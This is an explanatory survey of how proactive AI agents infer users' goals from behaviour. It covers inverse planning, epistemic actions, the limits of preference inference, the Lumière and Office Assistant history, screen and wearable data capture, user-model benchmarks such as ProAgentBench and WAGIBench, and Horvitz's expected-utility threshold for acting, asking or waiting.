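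Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason about goals in roughly this way. They showed 16 participants animations of a dot, described as an intelligent alien, moving through a simple maze with three possible destinations. When the animation paused partway, the participants rated how likely each destination was. In some mazes a wall blocked the direct route, and in others the wall had a gap. When the alien walked round a wall with a gap, participants thought it unlikely to be heading for the destination the gap led to. When the wall was solid, they did not count the same path against that destination. How much an observer can learn from an action depends on the alternatives, and an agent often doesn't know which alternatives its user was aware of. For example, not setting up a fare alert is evidence against a holiday only if the user knew the site offered alerts.

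A second experiment asked 16 people to look back at a completed path and judge what the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched several journeys and predicted the next one. The researchers compared the answers with four models:

| What the model assumes | Correlation, judging as the path unfolds | Correlation, judging in hindsight | Correlation, predicting a new journey |
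|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is whatever the latest move points to | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Inverse planning matched people's judgments very well when it assumed the right kind of goal, but no single kind was best in every experiment. The crude rule in the last row also did well in the first two experiments, because most paths led fairly clearly toward one destination.

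These correlations measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy about what somebody wants. The participants also had advantages that an agent working in a browser lacks. They could see the whole maze, they knew that the aliens were pursuing goals, and in the first two experiments the possible destinations were labeled with letters.

### Goals that are missing, changing or based on a mistake

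Suppose the Lisbon user is actually claiming compensation for a cancelled flight and needs to show what a replacement would have cost. They save a copy of each page of fares, which people with any of the three listed goals would rarely do. If this makes the observations a hundred times less probable under each of the three goals, the posteriors stay at 65, 9 and 26 per cent, because Bayes' rule divides all of the agent's confidence among the listed goals, however badly they fit.

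The denominator, which is the overall probability of the observations under the agent's list of goals, does provide a warning, since here it falls from 0.046 to 0.00046. But any long and detailed record has a tiny probability, so the agent needs to know roughly how low a probability is normal. Adding "something else" to the list helps only a little, because someone then has to estimate how likely this behaviour would be under a goal that nobody has thought of.

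Goals also change. In the second model in the table, the person may switch to a new goal after each action with probability $\gamma$. At zero, the model gives old actions as much weight as new ones, and at one, it considers only the latest action. The model best matched people's judgements with $\gamma$ at 0.25 when they judged as the path unfolded, and at 0.65 when they judged in hindsight. If a user stops planning a holiday because their leave request is refused on Wednesday, an agent with a low $\gamma$ will still count Monday's searches as evidence of the plan. An agent with a high $\gamma$ will lose track of a holiday the user is still planning whenever they spend an hour on something else.

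Allowing for stops on the way creates a different risk, which Baker and colleagues illustrate with someone walking home from work. One small detour could be an errand or just wandering, and a model that assumes an errand for every detour will fit any path perfectly but predict nothing. Inferring an errand becomes sound when the person passes the same shop from several starting points, especially if the shop is well out of the way.

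All of these models assume that the person knows the layout of the maze. *HELP! Providing Proactive Support in the Presence of Knowledge Asymmetry* (Caglar and Sreedharan, 2024) considers people who are mistaken about their surroundings. In its example, someone is crossing a kitchen to turn on one of two ovens, unaware of the oil on the floor in front of one of them. The method models the kitchen both as the person believes it to be and as it is, then estimates the probability that the person is following a plan that would work in the first model and fail in the second.

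The method, which was evaluated on planning benchmarks, needs a good estimate of what the person believes. Without one, an agent can mistake an error for a preference. If the Lisbon user thinks the school holidays start a week earlier than they do and searches for travel in that week, the agent may conclude that the user wants to travel in term time.

### Actions people take in order to think

Inverse planning in its simple form treats every action as either a step towards the goal or a lapse. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, found many actions that were neither. They recorded the keystrokes of people playing Tetris, a video game in which the player turns and shifts falling shapes to pack them together. A player who decided where a shape should go before moving it would need, on average, half the number of turns the shape can make before it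 looks the same again. Players turned shapes more often than that, and sometimes began before the whole shape had appeared, when they could hardly have known where to put it.

Players seem to turn shapes on the screen because it is quicker than imagining them turned. A quarter-turn took as little as 100 milliseconds by keystroke. Kirsh and Maglio estimated that a mental one took 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, but they based this on a pilot test with three players. They call such moves *epistemic actions*, because their main purpose is to make thinking easier, faster or more reliable. *Pragmatic actions* bring the person physically closer to the goal.

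Their clearest example is a move that looks like a mistake. In about 1 per cent of cases, a player about to drop a shape first slid it to the wall and back. Ordinary drops averaged 13 to 16 squares, but drops after this detour averaged 19 to 20. It is harder to judge which column a shape is in from a greater height, and the player can work it out by counting squares from the wall.

Online shoppers do much the same. Someone puts two flights and a suitcase in the basket just to see the total, then empties it. An agent that assumes every action is pragmatic would misread this as a decision to buy followed by a change of mind.

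Picking such actions out of a log is very hard. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, tried to do it for 173 games of Tetris by 59 players. They point out that a player who slides a shape to the right-hand wall and then three squares back may be counting columns, or may have seen a better place for it on the way. They had to try several definitions, and the loosest ones also included slips and indecision.

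By all of these definitions, the best players used few epistemic actions. This conflicts with *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, in which Maglio and Kirsh found that players undid a larger share of their moves as they improved. Destefano and colleagues suspect that the players in the earlier study never became very good. Both sides accept that epistemic actions exist. But if researchers with a complete record of a game that has only a few possible moves can't reliably tell whether a player is thinking or has changed their mind, an agent reading a browser log is unlikely to do better.

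Kirsh and Maglio suggest treating what the person knows as part of the situation. Sliding a shape to the wall and back then counts as progress, because the player ends up better informed. Inverse planning can in principle incorporate this by inferring beliefs and goals together, but Baker and colleagues note that the exact calculation is intractable and has to be approximated.

### Preferences and mistakes in the same behaviour

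A user might watch videos until one in the morning, five nights a week. The log is the same whether they love their late nights or would much rather sleep but can't stop. An agent should line up the next episode in the first case and suggest going to bed in the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of further observation would resolve this without added assumptions. They describe a person with two components. The *reward function* $R$ gives a number to every action in every situation, according to how much the person wants it. The *planner* $p$ turns those wants into behaviour, with all the person's biases and lapses. The result is the *policy* $\pi$, which specifies what the person would do in every situation:

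$$p(R)=\pi.$$

An observer sees only the behaviour $\pi$ and wants to recover the reward function $R$. But any reward function is consistent with $\pi$, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs $\pi$.

Scientists usually choose between competing explanations by preferring simpler ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't help here. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By that measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that everything they do is exactly what they want at that moment. Reversing both the person's goals and how they pursue them leaves the behaviour unchanged, because someone who unfailingly pursues what they want acts just like someone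 with the opposite wants who unfailingly defeats them. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.

They then conjecture that the explanation people would accept as sensible is more complicated than the absurd ones. In support, they point out how much detail any account of human bias has to contain, and how much people disagree about what is rational.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so the ambiguity can't come from a shortage of data. It also assumes that the observer knows nothing about how people plan, which is much less than any real agent knows. When $\beta$ is above zero, the formula for inverse planning already assumes that people tend to choose what is better for their goals, which rules out a person who always acts against those goals.

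Armstrong and Mindermann call premises of this kind *normative assumptions*. They think people must share some of them, because we often agree about when someone else is being irrational. But the assumption has to be roughly true of the person. An agent that treats mistakes as random noise will take each late night as more evidence that its user likes staying up, even though the user may be repeating the same mistake. Researchers have built models that infer both preferences and particular biases, such as short-sightedness, but someone has to decide which biases to include.

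Asking the user often resolves the ambiguity, but an answer is also behaviour, since the policy includes what the person would say. The agent therefore still has to assume that people answer honestly and know their own minds. This assumption is very safe for "Is the Lisbon trip for you?" but less safe for the late nights, where the user might answer differently at eleven in the evening than at eight the next morning. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change people's judgements of their own values.

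The result therefore matters most for an agent designed to improve its user's habits. An agent deciding whether to send a fare alert usually needs only a good prediction of whether the user will travel, and the theorem does not limit prediction.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

In 1993, Microsoft began research on inferring users' goals from their behaviour. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes the research behind the Office Assistant, the paperclip that shipped with Office 97. It distinguishes users' goals, which are the tasks they are focused on, from their needs, which are information or automated actions that would make those tasks quicker or easier.

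The project first tested how well human experts could infer a user's goals from observation. People with varying experience of Excel worked through a set of tasks, believing an experimental help system was tracking them. The system was really an expert in another room who could see the user's screen but did not know the tasks. The expert typed advice that appeared on a second monitor.

The experts could work out what users were trying to do, but it was difficult and they were usually unsure. Sometimes they understood suddenly after a period of confusion. Bad advice did harm because users took it seriously, even though they knew the system was experimental, and began trying the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed correctly, and gave more advice along the same lines.

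The studies also showed that useful cues included searching through menus, dwelling on one part of the document, pausing suddenly after a burst of activity, undoing something just done, and taking a long route when a shortcut was available. Excel did not identify any of these behaviors. At first it did not even provide a stream of low-level events, so the researchers had to persuade the Excel team to build a special version that did. They then wrote a small language for defining cues like "menu surfing" and "mouse meandering" as patterns in the stream, such as a set of events in a given order, or no action for a given number of seconds.

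The cues went into a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which circles represent uncertain things, arrows show which things influence others, and probabilities give the strength of each influence. In one small part of the network, the user's expertise and the difficulty of the task influence whether the user would welcome help. Wanting help makes a pause more likely, but so does a distraction unrelated to the task. If the system had evidence that the user was distracted, the pause would therefore be little evidence of whether they were stuck.

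Experts supplied the probabilities and decided how quickly each cue should lose influence, in some cases by giving it a half-life measured in user actions. This is a practical way to handle changing goals, though it depends on the experts' judgement of how long a goal lasts.

If a user searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused, the prototype opened a small window offering help. If the user ignored the window, it displayed an apology and closed. Users could also set the confidence threshold for offering help. At the end of a session, the prototype could recommend reading on recurring problems. The paper gives no figures for how often the prototype's guesses were right.

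Much of this did not reach the product:

| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals in each application, in less depth |
| Knowledge of the user | A lasting record of the user's competence | None |
| Evidence from actions | Combinations of events over time | A few simple actions, and only the most recent |
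| Typed questions | Combined with the evidence from actions | Analysed separately |
| Unrequested help | Offered when the user probably needed it | None based on this inference, which ran only for users who asked for help |

The last row is surprising because the paperclip was known for interrupting. Its unrequested offers of help with letters can't have come from Lumière's estimate of whether the user needed help, because the product did not use that estimate. So the paperclip is little evidence of whether that kind of inference works.

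A language model could now do much of what Lumière's experts did by hand. A developer can give it the log and ask for the goal directly. Or the model can suggest candidate goals and estimate how likely each action would be under each one, and ordinary code can then apply Bayes' rule. The second method lets a developer inspect the priors and count twenty copies of a screenshot as one observation. With either method, the model can suggest goals that no designer listed, such as the compensation claim, which is an advance on a fixed set of 40 problems.

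The experts in Lumière's studies knew the software well and could see everything on the screen, but their view of the user was still limited, and an agent's would be limited in the same way. They improved with practice, partly by breaking their advice into small steps and offering it less readily. They also learned to begin it with "if you are trying to do x", which left the user to say whether that was the goal.

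## Recording the situation and what more data adds

Lumière could observe only what its users did and typed in Excel. A current agent can capture the whole screen every second and, through smart glasses, the room as well. Its designers have to choose which sources to record, how often, how much history to keep, and whether to store the raw record or statements about the user.

### What to capture and how often

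*Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a proactive agent that runs on the user's own computer. The agent's model receives a series of screenshots, each linked to something the user did or to a meaningful change on the screen. The software may drop near-identical frames, but it moves any clicks, scrolls and keystrokes from a dropped frame to the next one it keeps. The model also receives its last few observations, the user's reaction to the message each one triggered, and broader statements about the user from long-term memory. Its instructions include a warning that these statements may describe an earlier task.

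For the three evenings of Lisbon searches, such a record would be very detailed about the fares. It would contain nothing about a conversation at lunch in which a colleague asked for a price. Other sources fill different gaps:

| Source | What it could add to the Lisbon case | What it would still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | The fares the user viewed and how long they stayed on each page | Anything that happened on the phone or away from a device |
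| Messages and email | The colleague's request, if it came in writing | A request made in person |
| Calendar | Free weeks, or a refused leave request | Plans that nobody has written down |
| Microphone | A remark to a partner about a holiday | Whether the remark was serious |
| Location and motion | The user is at home and sitting down | The reason for the search |

Motion data rarely helps distinguish between the three explanations, because people sit down to look at flights whatever their reason. Lee similarly argues that sensors may detect that someone is walking or sitting without showing whether they are stressed, distracted, available or about to do something. Lee also cites a project that used 700,000 person-days of wearable data to improve activity recognition. That should make a watch better at detecting a walk, but it doesn't show where the wearer is going or why.

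How often a system records determines which brief events it captures. For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) took a screenshot of volunteers' computers every second and acknowledge that they may have missed very short interactions. They also discarded events that lasted less than three seconds. A quick glance at the calendar while comparing fares could therefore go unrecorded, although it would be better evidence of a holiday than another minute on the fares page.

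Cameras on glasses have to record far less often because they drain the battery. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that normally takes a picture every 60 seconds, but every 5 seconds when the wearer is moving or near a place such as a shop or station. In the study's recordings, infrequent pictures did little harm while people stayed still but missed important events when the surroundings were changing. But a simpler system that controlled the camera with only the motion sensor took unnecessary pictures of uneventful walks and missed useful moments in shops and museums, presumably because people stand still to look at things.

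A single picture can also mislead, because a shelf of headphones looks the same whether the wearer is choosing a pair or walking past. ProAgent therefore compares consecutive frames and treats a steady view as a sign of interest.

Some evidence is missing because people deliberately removed it, usually for a good reason. Tang and colleagues filtered out banking and medical applications, used a model to detect names, phone numbers and passwords, and let participants delete any screenshot. They acknowledge that this may bias the data towards less sensitive work. It also makes goals harder to infer, because money and health are often the reasons for what people do. If the Lisbon user checks their bank balance and then stops looking at flights, the balance may well explain why, but the filtered record would show only that they stopped. An agent should treat what happened in the missing minutes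 as unknown, rather than assume that nothing happened.

### How a general user model works

A raw record soon becomes too long for a model to reread at every decision. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) instead turn the record into a *general user model*, a collection of short statements about a person. Each statement, called a proposition, has a confidence score. Applications can search the collection for what they need to know about the user.

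The system takes a screenshot when the user types or uses the mouse, and a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, describes what has changed. An *audit* step then decides whether to keep this observation. It retrieves stored information about how the user shares information, and checks the kind of data, whom it concerns and who would receive it. For example, if a professor discusses money only with his spouse, the audit should block a screenshot of his banking password.

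In the *propose* step, a language model first explains how the observation relates to the user, then writes a proposition and assigns it a confidence score. Suppose a friend's wedding invitation appears on the screen. The model gives a confidence of 1.0 to the proposition that the user is invited, because the invitation is visible, but only 0.4 to the proposition that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, because that is a guess. The system links each proposition to the observations it was based on, so it can check them later.

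The *retrieve* step looks for older propositions related to the new one. A keyword search gives each a relevance score $r$, which the system reduces with age:

$$\tilde r = r\,e^{-2\alpha t}.$$

Here $t$ is the proposition's age in days, and $\alpha$ is a decay score assigned by the language model. After a day, a proposition keeps 82 per cent of its relevance if $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 14 per cent if $\alpha$ is 1. One example in the paper reverses the scale, giving 1.0 to a fact that hardly ages. The language model then labels each result as identical, similar or unrelated to the new proposition.

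In the *revise* step, the model rewrites related propositions in light of each other. This can raise confidence, or lower it when propositions conflict. In one example, the system had stored that the user occasionally looked at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6 out of 10. It then recorded the user sending such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, also with a confidence of 6. The revised version was "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. Two uncertain observations became a certainty about the person's habits, which is a large increase in confidence even if the observations were independent.

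Shaikh and colleagues also built an assistant called Gumbo, which uses the model to suggest and carry out tasks. In the wedding example, it combines the invitation with propositions that the user has no formal clothes and needs to save money, and looks for a cheap suit to rent. It can infer the need to save money from the user recently checking their bank account. A stricter audit would remove that kind of evidence.

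### Two evaluations of the statements

In the first evaluation, 18 people fed their last 200 emails into the system. Each then judged 30 propositions, ten from the full system and ten from each of two simpler versions. They rated 76 per cent of the full system's propositions as correct. The simpler versions were about as accurate, at 73 per cent without retrieval and 74 per cent without retrieval or revision. In side-by-side comparisons, however, people preferred the full system's propositions 62 per cent of the time, against 46 and 42 per cent for the other two.

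The researchers also tested *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the system is right. They used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct proposition, 0 for an incorrect one), so lower scores are better. The full system scored 0.17, against 0.36 without retrieval, and all of its highest-confidence propositions were correct. But a system that gave every proposition a confidence of 76 per cent would still have scored about 0.18.

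The second evaluation put Gumbo on five people's computers for five days. For the first 24 hours it only gathered data, and then it began to make suggestions. Participants judged 79 per cent of a sample of its propositions to be accurate. Shaikh and colleagues describe these propositions as also calibrated, with errors coming from too little confidence, but the Brier score was 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 that results from giving every proposition a confidence of 50 per cent. An application that used Gumbo's confidence scores uncorrected would therefore have done worse than one that ignored them, although a consistent lack of confidence may be easy to correct.

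Participants gave 25 per cent of Gumbo's suggestions a 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. One participant received a plan for moving house that took account of the roommate, the budget and the moving date, even though half of the conversation with the roommate was not in English. About 21 per cent of suggestions were on the right track but failed in execution. Other suggestions came when the user was finishing the task or had already finished it. All five participants pointed out that the system missed what happened away from the computer. The participants knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well Gumbo would work for other people.

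### Why a true statement may not reveal the goal

The system correctly inferred from one participant's email that they were probably a frequent traveller. If the Lisbon user were one too, a holiday would be more probable, but this would be true on every evening of the year. The errand might also be more probable, since colleagues are likely to ask a frequent traveller what flights cost.

Obvious statements about a user are easy to get right. Shaikh and colleagues give the example that somebody is using their computer. One of Gumbo's participants, reading correct statements about themselves, asked, "What's so special about this?" Such obvious statements may explain why the simpler versions of the system were about as accurate as the full one.

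An inbox also contains what other people want from the user. One participant's model treated a phishing email as evidence of the participant's own interests, with fairly high confidence.

An agent often needs a particular fact that matters only to the task at hand, such as the refused leave request. *MemU-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that operate phones, has 118 vaguely worded tasks that an agent can complete only by finding such facts in a long record of phone use. Its designers argue that earlier tests of personalization used history only to extract stable preferences, such as habits and tastes.

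Even there, the user's instruction gives the agent some idea of what to look for. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, points out that memory tests usually provide such a cue, whereas a deployed agent must notice when something it has stored becomes relevant. Without a request, nothing prompts it to check the calendar before sending a fare alert. *MemoProAgent* (2026) uses first-person video to test whether an assistant can recognize when a memory is relevant. The assistant receives no query, and its help counts as correct only if it comes within the right period and is faithful to the relevant memory.

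### Predicting when people will turn to AI

ProAgentBench tests how much a model can infer from a record of real work. Volunteers, mostly students, recorded more than 500 hours of computer use over a month. The software started a new event when they switched applications, which gave 28,528 events. Of these, 7,222 (about 25 per cent) involved an AI tool.

In the main experiment, a model received the previous five minutes of a user's activity and had to decide whether the user needed help now and, if so, which of 16 kinds, such as information lookup or coding. Users counted as needing help if they turned to an AI tool at that moment. This definition avoids guessing what people wanted, but users who would have welcomed help but didn't think to ask count as not needing it.

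Tang and colleagues kept each user's history separate and split the data by time, so that models could not use later events to predict earlier ones. For cases where no help was needed, they left out easy ones, such as periods of inactivity, and chose moments that resembled those when people asked for help. They don't give the ratio of cases where help was needed to cases where it wasn't, but it was about one to one, judging by the untrained models' accuracy, *precision* (the share of interventions that users wanted) and *recall* (the share of real needs that the agent met).

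On a balanced set, a program that always answers "help" has a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 50 per cent. The *F1 score*, which combines the two, is then

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.5\times 1}{0.5+1}\approx 67\%.$$

For the kind of help, a program could always answer "information lookup", the commonest category, which accounts for 35 per cent of all AI uses in the data. The models did little better than these two rules:

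| System | Timing accuracy | Timing F1 | Intention accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "help" and always "information lookup" | 50% | 67% | About 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.9% | 68.1% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.3% | 69.7% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.4% | 69.5% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 53.0% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 66.7% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.7% | 66.1% | 35.3% |

Four of the six models had recall above 93 per cent because they answered "help" nearly every time. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best at distinguishing when to help from when not to, but it was still wrong in more than a third of cases.

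Asking the models to reason step by step raised the best F1 to 71.3 per cent, which two models reached. But the figures for those two runs are consistent only if about 55 per cent of the cases were positive, perhaps because some unreadable answers were dropped. Always answering "help" would then have scored 71 or 72 per cent. In one example, a user was browsing several tabs, and a model that answered directly correctly left them alone. When it reasoned step by step, it decided that so many tabs might mean information overload and offered help.

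Even a correct category would often be too coarse. All three explanations of the Lisbon searches could count as information lookup.

These models are all out of date, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. The comparisons below give the same model different data, so their results are more likely to apply to newer models, although a stronger model might make better use of a long record.

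### How much history, and in what form

Tang and colleagues varied the history from ten seconds to ten minutes, and timing predictions gradually improved with a longer history. Intention accuracy also rose, but gained little after five minutes. To see where the useful evidence was, they looked for the screenshots most similar to each conversation with an AI tool. Most came from the last few minutes, and the rest were spread over earlier ones. The search went back only ten minutes, so it could not have found a message the colleague sent last week.

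The researchers also gave the models longer-term memory in three forms. One retrieved five similar events from the user's past. Another supplied short descriptions of the user's habits, called personas, such as "User frequently consults API docs while coding". The third, a *knowledge graph*, mainly supplied base rates: how often earlier events in the same application had involved a need for help, and which kinds of help went with that application and with words in the window title. For the three models with detailed results, intention accuracy was:

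| Memory given to the model | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-VL-Plus | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 37.1% | 35.3% |
| Similar past events | 28.2% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| Personas | 24.0% | 29.2% | 27.0% |
| Base rates | 37.6% | 40.9% | 37.5% |

The most useful memory was base rates, which in effect served as a prior. Averaged across the models, they raised intention accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, from 31.2 to 39.6 per cent, and timing accuracy by 6.4 points, from 53.7 to 60.1 per cent. Tang and colleagues report these gains as improvements of 26.9 and 11.8 per cent, which are relative figures.

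Personas lowered intention accuracy for all three models by 4 to 8 points. But they brought the models' predictions of the user's requests much closer to the real ones, raising a measure of similarity in meaning from about 0.28 to 0.43. Similar past events did the same. Information about a user's habits apparently helped the models predict the subject of a request but not the kind of help wanted. That would make sense if the personas mostly described lasting interests. However, the researchers did not report whether the personas were accurate, so poor descriptions might also explain the lower intention accuracy.

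Replacing the text extracted from the screen with a screenshot also had mixed effects. GPT-4o-mini's timing accuracy fell from 54.9 to 52.5 per cent, while its intention accuracy rose from 28.4 to 34.0 per cent. Qwen3-VL-Plus showed the same pattern, with a smaller gain in intention accuracy.

A longer record can also make a model less accurate. In *PASK*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on transcripts of 100 real spoken sessions. At every turn, the model had to offer help or stay silent. The score averaged accuracy on turns that called for help and accuracy on turns that didn't, so a model that always or never helped would score 50. Gemini-3-Flash scored 85.6 over the first four turns but only 70.8 over turns 57 to 60. GPT-5-Mini fell from 86.7 to 70.3, mostly because its accuracy on turns that called for help fell from 80 to 51 per cent.

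Later turns, which only long sessions have, may be harder. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because IntentFlow, a model Xie and colleagues trained for the task, stayed above 80 throughout.

Stored preferences can also reduce accuracy. In tests of ProAgent, accuracy fell as the researchers added preferences unrelated to the current situation, such as dietary preferences while the wearer was waiting for a bus. Selecting only the preferences that suited the type of scene improved accuracy by up to 13.9 per cent and made the preference section of the input 6.5 times shorter.

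### Training on records of real work

Training made a larger difference than memory in ProAgentBench. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on either 741 examples from the recordings or the same number of examples written by a language model:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Timing accuracy | Timing F1 | Intention accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 57.3% | 66.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained on synthetic examples | 62.1% | 70.2% | 34.8% |
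| Trained on real examples | 74.0% | 78.5% | 42.1% |

The model trained on real examples clearly beat both simple rules. Its precision rose from 54.7 to 71.2 per cent while its recall hardly changed, so it left people alone more often without missing more of their needs. Qwen3-VL-8B improved less, with its timing accuracy rising from 51.7 to 63.5 per cent.

Real records differ from synthetic ones in their timing. People tend to use AI tools several times in quick succession and then not for a long while. Tang and colleagues measured this with a *burstiness* score,

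$$B=\frac{\sigma-\mu}{\sigma+\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the average gap between uses and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gaps. The score is about 0 if the uses occur at random and approaches 1 if they are tightly clustered. It was 0.787 for the participants. When a language model decided at the same moments whether a user would turn to AI, it was only 0.166.

Some of the improvement may be specific to these participants. Because the researchers split each user's data by time, the training examples probably came from the same people as the test cases. The model could have learned this group's habits, such as using AI mostly in a browser, which it could not have learned from the synthetic examples. So the results don't show how well it would work for other people.

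The balanced test also makes needs look more common than they were. About a quarter of recorded events involved AI. If help were wanted at a quarter of moments and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the trained model's precision would fall to about 46 per cent. Its precision would probably be higher than that in practice, since ordinary moments should be easier to judge than the look-alikes in the test.

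### Cameras, microphones and other sensors

Smart glasses can record some of what screenshots miss. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares people with models on such recordings. Its test, WAGIBench, contains 3,477 short recordings, 29 hours in all, in which 348 participants acted out 165 scripts. In one script, the participant puts one item in the recycling bin and keeps an item of a different type in front of them. Their goal is to find out whether the second item can be recycled.

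Given four possible goals, people picked the right one 93 per cent of the time and the best model 84 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent. A proactive agent has no list of goals to choose from unless it writes one itself. When the models had to state the goal without a list, even the larger ones produced a relevant goal only 55 per cent of the time.

The human score shows that these recordings usually contained enough evidence to identify the goal. But the researchers wrote the cues into the scripts, and they tested people on a subset of 586 recordings for which annotators agreed closely. A person wearing glasses at home may not do anything that makes their goal so clear.

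WAGIBench also compares data sources. Each recording comes with video, audio, the contents of seven apps such as a calendar and messages, and a history of earlier recordings. Adding a source improved the models' results when it contained a relevant cue and did little harm when it didn't. This looks more encouraging than the results for long conversations and irrelevant preferences, but the models had much less to search through. The history contained at most five earlier recordings, and where history mattered, the researchers made sure that one of them came from the same script. An agent with a year of recordings would have to find the relevant one among thousands. The app data was synthetic, and the researchers put the relevant cue there on purpose.

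An earlier test by much of the ProAgent team used almost no video. In *ContextAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had people write 200 descriptions of what someone might see, hear and receive as phone notifications, then used language models to expand the set to 1,000. Their system was up to 8.5 per cent more accurate than the alternatives at judging whether to help. In one scenario, the user reaches a bus stop just after the bus has left. In a written description that mentions the departing bus, the important detail has already been picked out, whereas a camera would also record the shelter, the advertisements and everyone else in the street. The researchers paired 300 of the examples with video and audio, but took much of the video from a stock-footage site.

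ProAgent itself was tested under more realistic conditions. Twenty people in five cities recorded 92 hours of daily life with a camera and a phone, then marked when they would have accepted help. Removing the wearer's stated preferences lowered the F1 score by 15.1 per cent, mainly because the assistant missed needs that were not apparent from the scene alone. Removing its recent history lowered the score by 21.2 per cent. This history held only the last few observations and responses, with four records working best, and it helped mainly by stopping the assistant from repeating itself. The result is therefore good evidence that an agent should remember what it has just said, but only weak evidence that history helps it infer what the wearer wants.

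Several of ProAgent's mistakes involved scenes it had described correctly. It offered to compare prices for a participant looking at a cheap everyday product, but this participant wanted comparisons only for expensive things such as electronics. The camera could record the product and how long the participant looked at it, but not how little they cared about saving money on it.

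## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

An agent that puts the probability of a Lisbon holiday at 65 per cent should decide what to do based on that probability, how much correct help would benefit the user and how much trouble wrong help would cause. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) combines these in a rule that research on proactive agents still uses. The paper, published a year after the one on Lumière, also describes an assistant that followed the rule.

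### LookOut and its four outcomes

The assistant, LookOut, helped people arrange meetings in Microsoft Outlook. When someone opened an email, it used a text classifier to estimate the probability that they would want to look at their calendar or make an appointment. Horvitz first trained the classifier on about 500 messages relevant to scheduling and 500 irrelevant ones. If LookOut acted, it searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

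This inference was much easier than the Lisbon one because LookOut considered only one goal, which the email often nearly stated. The inference could still be wrong, since an email saying "Lunch on Friday was lovely" mentions a day and a meal but doesn't require an appointment.

There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the agent acts ($A$) and whether the user has the goal ($G$). Each has a *utility* $u$, a number for how good it is for the user:

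| | User has the goal | User does not have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | $u(A,G)$ | $u(A,\neg G)$ |
| Agent does nothing | $u(\neg A,G)$ | $u(\neg A,\neg G)$ |

The agent doesn't know which column applies, so it weights the two columns by their probabilities. If $p$ is the probability that the user has the goal, given the evidence, the expected utilities of acting and of doing nothing are

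$$EU(A)=p\,u(A,G)+(1-p)\,u(A,\neg G),$$

$$EU(\neg A)=p\,u(\neg A,G)+(1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G).$$

The agent should act when the first is larger. Only two differences matter for this comparison. One is the benefit of correct help, $B=u(A,G)-u(\neg A,G)$. The other is the cost of wrong help, $C=u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)$. Acting and doing nothing are equally good when $pB=(1-p)C$, which gives the threshold

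$$p^*=\frac{C}{B+C}.$$

The threshold depends on the circumstances. Horvitz notes that wrong help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. A large screen lowers it, because an unwanted calendar window covers less of what the user is looking at. A user in a hurry loses more if the agent fails to help, which also lowers it. But people in a hurry may also be less patient with wrong help, so the overall effect of hurrying is hard to predict.

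### A worked example, with and without questions

Suppose correct help saves the user 4 minutes and wrong help wastes 6. The threshold is then $6/(4+6)=0.60$, so an agent that can only act or wait should act when the inferred goal is more than 60 per cent likely to be right.

Horvitz also considers a third option, asking the user. Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants help, and suppose that wanted help saves 4 minutes and unwanted help wastes 6. Acting without asking then saves $4p-6(1-p)$ minutes on average, and waiting saves none. If a question takes the user half a minute and always reveals the goal, the agent helps only when the user wants help, so asking saves $4p-0.5$ minutes on average.

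Asking is better than waiting when $4p$ is more than 0.5, that is, when $p$ is above 0.125. Acting is better than asking when the expected time lost to wrong help, $6(1-p)$ minutes, is less than the half minute the question takes, that is, when $p$ is above about 0.92.

| Probability of the goal | Average gain from acting | Average gain from asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −5.0 minutes | −0.1 minutes | Wait |
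| 19% | −4.1 minutes | 0.3 minutes | Ask |
| 65% | 0.5 minutes | 2.1 minutes | Ask |
| 95% | 3.5 minutes | 3.3 minutes | Act |

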